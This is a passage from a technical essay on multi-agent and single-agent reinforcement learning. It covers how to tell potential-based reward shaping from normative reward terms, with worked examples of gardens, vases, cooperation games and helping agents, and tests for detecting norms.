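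By the same calculation, the number of cooperating neighbours an agent needs before cooperating becomes the better choice depends on β. The table lists these numbers alongside the cooperation levels that Ren and colleagues measured when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 1.3.

| β | Cooperating neighbours needed, out of four | Measured cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 98% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 82% |
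| 0.7 | 4 | 15% |

Each game starts with a random half of the agents cooperating, so an agent has two cooperating neighbours on average. That is just enough to sustain cooperation when β is 0.5. When β is 0.7, cooperation could still sustain itself in principle, but an agent needs all four neighbours to cooperate, and the population mostly defects. Ren and colleagues report that cooperation survives in clusters, which fits this explanation because an agent inside a cluster is surrounded by cooperators.

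It also helps to explain why a few uncooperative agents reduce cooperation so much. With β at 0.6, replacing 10 per cent of the population with agents that ignored the reputation reward cut cooperation from 82 to 35 per cent, and replacing 30 per cent eliminated it.

The experiments also separate the effect of seeing reputations from the effect of being rewarded according to them. In one version, agents could see each other's reputations, but their rewards depended only on the game. In another, they could see only past actions.

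| Game | Past actions only | Reputation visible | Reputation visible and in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Mild stag hunt | 10% | 98% | 100% |
| Strong stag hunt | 28% | 99% | 100% |

In the stag hunts, joint cooperation is already an equilibrium, and seeing reputations was enough for the agents to find it. In the strong prisoner's dilemma they cooperated only when the reward itself changed. Information can sometimes produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma too, as it did in the mild one, presumably because agents can learn to treat neighbours with good reputations better, much as Pavlov uses its memory of the last round.

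The reputation reward is therefore a normative term, although the paper calls it reward shaping. It is meant to make agents cooperate where their payoffs favour defection, and it does this by changing which choices are best. It also has a critical weight. In the idealised calculation, cooperation among cooperators is an equilibrium only if β is below 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

The learned ratings seem to matter less than the change in the reward. Ren and colleagues also tried fixed rating rules. The simplest, which rates cooperation as good and defection as bad, produced 80 per cent cooperation, compared with 82 per cent for the learned ratings. A more elaborate rule, which also rates agents as good for refusing to help those with bad reputations, produced no cooperation.

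### Is a selected convention a norm?

Suppose a designer uses a potential to get two robots to keep left, and they continue to do so after the designer removes it. The designer can reasonably be said to have given them a norm. People keep to one side of the road partly because everyone else does, and most people would call this a norm even though each driver benefits from following it. Such a norm also takes little effort to maintain, since a robot that breaks it collides and reduces its own return.

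But the potential gave neither robot a reason to keep left except that the other one does. If one of them moves to a garden where everyone keeps right, it will learn to keep right. The designer should want this from a traffic convention, but not from a rule against exploiting others. The shaped agent of Babes and colleagues adapted to its partners in the same way, learning to cooperate with one that could retaliate and to defect against one that never would.

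Shaping that selects an equilibrium doesn't meet the definition of a normative term, because no agent gains by being the only one to leave it. It seems better to say that the designer has selected a convention, and to keep "normative term" for rewards that would hold the agents to a rule they would otherwise gain by breaking.

*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) blurs this distinction by presenting potential-based rewards as a means of "policy alignment" while repeating the proof that they leave the Nash equilibria unchanged. Such rewards may well bring agents to a better equilibrium. They can't make an agent keep a rule that it would gain by breaking while the others keep it, and they can't protect anything outside the agents' own payoffs. If two robots can both cross a flowerbed without getting in each other's way,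 and crossing is best for each whatever the other does, then there is no equilibrium in which they spare the flowers for a potential to select.

To stop an agent from exploiting a player that always cooperates, a designer would have to change the payoffs. In the game of Babes and colleagues, the agent gains 1 per round by defecting against such a player, so a penalty above 1 would be enough. But a penalty on every defection would again make the agent easy to exploit. The designer could instead apply it only when the agent defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. An agent that avoided this penalty and otherwise defected would be playing tit-for-tat, which earned about 2.93 against the Q-learner and did not exploit the cooperator.

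## Telling the two apart, and using both together

A penalty for defecting and a potential that favours cooperation look much alike in code, since each is a line that adds a number to the reward, and the line's purpose may not be documented. In a small environment, the formula alone can be enough to determine whether the term is shaping. Experiments with trained agents give weaker evidence, but they can also show whether a norm is strong enough to change behaviour.

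### Solving for the potential

To test whether a term F is potential-based, one can try to solve F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for Φ. This gives one linear equation per move and one unknown per state. If the task ends, it is easiest to start at the goal, where the potential must be zero, and work backwards.

The flowerbed penalty of 2 isn't potential-based, because the two routes to the goal give the start different potentials. On the route through the bed, the move from the bed to the goal has an added reward of 0, so the bed's potential must be 0. The move onto the bed has an added reward of −2, so −2 = 0.9 × 0 − Φ(start), and the start's potential must be 2. Along the path, every added reward is 0, and working back from the goal gives the start a potential of 0. If the term is instead −1.8 for entering the bed and +2 for leaving it, the bed's potential is −2 and both routes give the start a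 potential of 0, so the term is shaping regardless of what the programmer called it.

For tasks that never end, a proof by Jenner and colleagues also provides a way to test whether an added reward is potential-based shaping. The test starts from a state where the agent can wait and from which it can reach every other state. The added reward for waiting there, divided by γ − 1, is that state's potential. The added rewards along the shortest routes from that state then determine the other potentials, and the last step is to check the added rewards for the remaining moves against these potentials.

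We can apply the recipe to the norms for the vase. Waiting beside the whole vase has an added reward of 0, so that state has a potential of 0. Under the rule that rewards discounted improvement, breaking the vase adds −0.9, so the broken state has a potential of −0.9 / 0.9 = −1. If the rule is shaping, waiting beside the broken vase should add 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1. It does, so the rule is shaping, with a potential that its designer never wrote down. Under the rule that subtracts 1 once, the broken state would have a potential of −1.11, and waiting there should add 0.11, but it adds 0, so this rule is not shaping.

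### Loops and routes

Without discounting, Parr's loop test is quicker. It requires the added rewards around every closed loop to sum to zero. The added rewards for stepping onto the flowerbed and back sum to −2, so the penalty fails. But if the robot can't turn back, the garden has no loops, and the penalty passes even though it makes crossing the flowerbed worse than walking round it.

With discounting, the loop test can be wrong in both directions. A shaping term with the γ left out passes the test, as the earlier example showed, and a correct term can fail it. For example, if the potential is 5 on the bed and 0 at the start, stepping from the bed to the start adds −5 and stepping back adds 4.5, so the loop sums to −0.5.

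Jenner and colleagues compare two routes with the same start, end and number of moves. Over T moves, the discounted sum of a potential-based term is γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start), so it must be the same for both routes. The lengths have to match because γᵀ depends on T.

For example, a robot might have to cross a lawn of two by two squares from one corner to the opposite one, through either a square of flowers or a square of grass.

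| Added term | Sum through the flowers | Sum through the grass |
|---|---|---|
| −2 for entering the flowers | −2 | 0 |
| −1.8 for entering the flowers, +2 for leaving them | −1.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 0 | 0 |
| −2 for entering the last corner | 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 | −1.8 |

The different sums in the top row rule out a potential, but equal sums for one pair of routes do not prove that one exists. In the bottom row, a robot that can wait can delay the last penalty. Two three-move routes to the same corner then give −1.62 if it waits at the start and −1.8 if it goes straight there and waits at the end.

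Checking every pair of two-move routes is enough if any two moves from the same state can lead to a common state one move later. This holds wherever the robot can undo every move, because both routes can return to where they started. It doesn't hold in the garden, where the bed is one move from the goal and the first path state is two moves away. The comparison there needs three-move routes, so the robot that crosses the bed then waits one move at the goal. The sums are −2 for crossing the bed and 0 for taking the path.

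Even a complete route test misses some norms. Suppose the robot must choose between two gates that lock behind it and lead to gardens that never join. Routes through different gates never end in the same place, so a penalty on one gate passes the test, even though it may decide which gate the robot takes. Detecting such a norm requires comparing the totals over endless routes.

### Too many states to check

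In large environments, a program can search for the potential. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) represents Φ as a neural network and adjusts it to find an equivalent reward that is easier for people to understand. Training the network instead to make γΦ(s') − Φ(s) match F on a large sample of moves would test whether F is potential-based shaping. If a mismatch remains, either no potential exists or the training failed to find it.

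We can also measure how far apart R and R + F are, ignoring any difference due to shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) puts both rewards into a standard form that is the same for all rewards related by shaping, then computes a distance from the correlation between the two forms. The distance is 0 when they are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly opposed. *STARC* (2023) uses standard forms that also ignore changes that move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's average reward. For example, they ignore a bonus for landing on the left half of the bed and an equal penalty for landing on the right when the wind makes both sides equally likely.

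The result of any such method depends on which moves it includes. A sample from a well-behaved robot contains hardly any steps onto the flowers, so a penalty there barely changes the distance. The 2020 method includes every conceivable move, and Jenner and colleagues object that counting impossible moves can make the distance unreasonably large. A distance above zero also doesn't mean that the best behaviour has changed, as the flowerbed penalty of 0.5 shows.

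### Training again without the term

To find out what a term does in a particular environment, one can train a second agent from scratch without it and compare the two agents. Switching the term off in a trained agent would not show its effect, because an agent that has stopped learning will keep walking round the bed whether or not the reward penalises crossing it.

Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison in a task where a submarine searches for treasure. The submarine loses 1 per move, and the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. They trained agents with 100 different weightings of time against treasure. Some agents had no shaping, some had a helpful potential, and others had a bad one that drew the submarine towards a corner far from any treasure.

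The helpful potential sped up learning and the bad one slowed it down, but all three groups ended with the same two policies. One policy went to the nearest treasure, worth 1, and the other went to the most valuable, worth 124 and 19 moves away. No weighting makes any of the eight treasures in between the best choice. When the researchers changed the treasure values so that each of the ten was best under some weighting, all three groups learned all ten policies.

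Comparing the agents earlier in training would have been misleading, because those with the helpful potential also reached some of the treasures in between at first and only later stopped reaching them. Such temporary differences are expected, since Wiewiora showed that shaping is equivalent to using different starting estimates. A difference between two agents is evidence of a norm only if both have finished learning, which is hard to establish in a large environment.

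Finding no difference isn't conclusive either, as with the robots in the muddy garden. The comparison has to include places where the task reward favours trampling.

With several agents, the test can misclassify correct shaping as a norm. Mannion and colleagues also had nine agents control power generators to meet demand at low cost and with low emissions. In 240,000 simulated hours after training, the fuel cost was $28.2 billion without shaping, $27.5 billion with a potential that favoured high output, and $29.6 billion with one that favoured low output. Emissions were 40 per cent higher with the low-output potential than without shaping. Mannion and colleagues attribute the differences to the agents reaching different equilibria, although the results don't rule out incomplete learning. They suggest using potentials to steer agents towards one objective. This would select among existing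 equilibria without adding new ones, as with the robots that learned to keep left.

### Raising the price of compliance

Another test keeps the added term but makes compliance take more moves. A well-trained robot with a flowerbed penalty of 2 walks round the bed if the path takes three or four moves, and crosses the bed if the path takes five. An observer who knows the task reward but not the penalty could infer from this switch that the penalty lies between 1.71 and 2.44, the critical weights for the four- and five-move paths. A robot with a potential of −2 on the bed would cross however long the path was.

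Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, adapted the idea from animal research, where experimenters measure how hard an animal will work for a reward. Their simulation has a tall agent and a short one, which live on red and yellow fruit. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and digest both colours but can't tell them apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30 per cent of its attempts to pick from shrubs.

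Helping means that the short agent tries and fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks it and drops it, and the short agent eats it. The researchers put the red and yellow fruit on opposite sides of a barren desert so that the tall agent, which could eat well on the red side, would lose eating time whenever it crossed over to help.

The tall agent's reward was the fruit it ate minus β times the amount by which its recent rewards exceeded the short agent's. No later reward cancels this deduction, so it isn't reward shaping. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, on deserts up to 15 squares wide and tested them on widths from 0 to 20. As the desert widened, the agent with the highest β consistently helped more than the one with the middle β. The agent with the lowest β stopped helping altogether once helping required a sacrifice.

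One would expect this pattern from norms of different weights, but Mao and colleagues decline to conclude that one agent behaved more morally than another. An agent may keep helping because it is insensitive to costs of every kind. Ruling this out would require raising the cost of a morally neutral behaviour too and checking that the agent gives it up. Mao and colleagues didn't run that comparison, and they doubt that their agents would act differently if the short agent weren't there.

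In the garden example, the neutral comparison could be a second shortcut that crosses bare gravel and saves just as many moves. A robot that takes the gravel shortcut but walks round the flowers has a norm about flowers, while one that walks round both may only have a habit of taking the long way.

In this test, incomplete training can make an agent appear to follow an absolute prohibition, because an agent that can't adapt to a new desert width will repeat its old route however long it becomes. Mao and colleagues tried to avoid this by training on many desert widths and giving the agents a memory, so that they could adjust without further learning. Incomplete training can also cause the opposite error, if an agent stops helping at 20 squares only because it never learned to cross a desert that wide.

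### A norm with shaping on top

A designer who wants both a norm and faster learning can use

R + N + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The weight on the normative term N has to exceed its critical value. The agent should then learn to maximise R + N, so the shaping potential Φ should estimate the optimal values under R + N, not under R alone.

With the flowerbed penalty of 2, those values are 8.1 at the start, 10 on the bed, 9 and 10 along the path, and 0 at the goal. The first step onto the path has a combined reward of 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. The first step onto the bed has a combined reward of −2 + 0.9 × 10 − 8.1 = −1.1, which is the full difference in return between the two routes (7 across the bed and 8.1 along the path). Every other move on either route has a combined reward of 0. The first time the robot steps onto the bed, it therefore learns how much total return it loses by crossing, and it can tell that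 the path is better before it has reached the goal. The norm stays in force whether or not the designer later removes the shaping.

It matters more which reward the potentials come from if the penalty arrives late. Suppose the robot incurs the 2 when it leaves the bed. These are the combined rewards for its first step:

| Potentials | Onto the bed | Onto the path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal values for the task alone | 0 | −0.9 |
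| Optimal values for task and norm together | −0.9 | 0 |

Potentials based on the task alone first draw the robot onto the flowers, where it has to learn about the penalty. It would still end up taking the path, since potential-based shaping preserves the optimum of R + N even when the potential is poor, but it would do more damage while learning.

Nobody has the exact values before training, so in practice Φ is an estimate, perhaps from a simplified garden. How much Φ helps also depends on the agent's starting value estimates. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a finding that, for agents that usually take the best-looking action and sometimes explore at random, the benefit depends on how optimistic those estimates are compared with the potentials. With exact values as potentials, Müller and Kudenko recommend starting between zero and the smallest penalty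 for a wrong move, which means between −1.1 and 0 in the garden with the penalty on entry. With estimates in that range, the path looks best as soon as the robot has tried it once. If the estimates start above zero, the robot has to try everything, perhaps several times. If they start far below zero, whichever route it tries first may look best, including the one over the flowers.

### Keeping the task and the norm separate

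Some designers prefer not to add R and N together. For this case, Mannion and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Pareto optimal policies unchanged, whether the designer shapes each objective with its own potential or shapes a weighted sum. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from every policy's return on each objective, so no comparison between policies changes. As with a single objective, the potential must be zero where the task ends.

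In this example, the start has a potential of 4 for the task and −2 for the norm:

| Policy | Task return | Norm return | Task return, shaped | Norm return, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 9 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| Walking round | 8.1 | 0 | 4.1 | 2 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | −4 | 2 |

Crossing the flowers and walking round them are both Pareto optimal, before and after shaping. Standing still is not, because walking round is just as good for the norm and better for the task. The theorem therefore guarantees that shaping preserves the available trade-offs, but not that the robot will choose the one that spares the flowers. Making it walk round still requires a large enough weight on the norm, a priority for the norm, or a threshold.

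Shaping the norm reward keeps the policies in the same order, but it can change which ones meet a threshold. If the designer requires a norm return of at least 0, the robot is not allowed to cross. After shaping, crossing has a norm return of exactly 0, so it is allowed, and the robot will choose it for its higher task return. To prevent this, the designer has to raise the threshold by 2 as well or set the norm's potential to zero at the start.

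The guarantee also covers only the shaping, not the rest of the method. *PRISM* (2026), a method for learning several objectives, uses shaping that it describes as preserving the optimal policy, but it also allows only policies that treat mirror-image situations in mirror-image ways. This improves generalisation in its simulated tasks. But if two robots met head-on in a perfectly symmetrical garden, such a restriction would stop them from learning to keep left, however large the reward for doing so.
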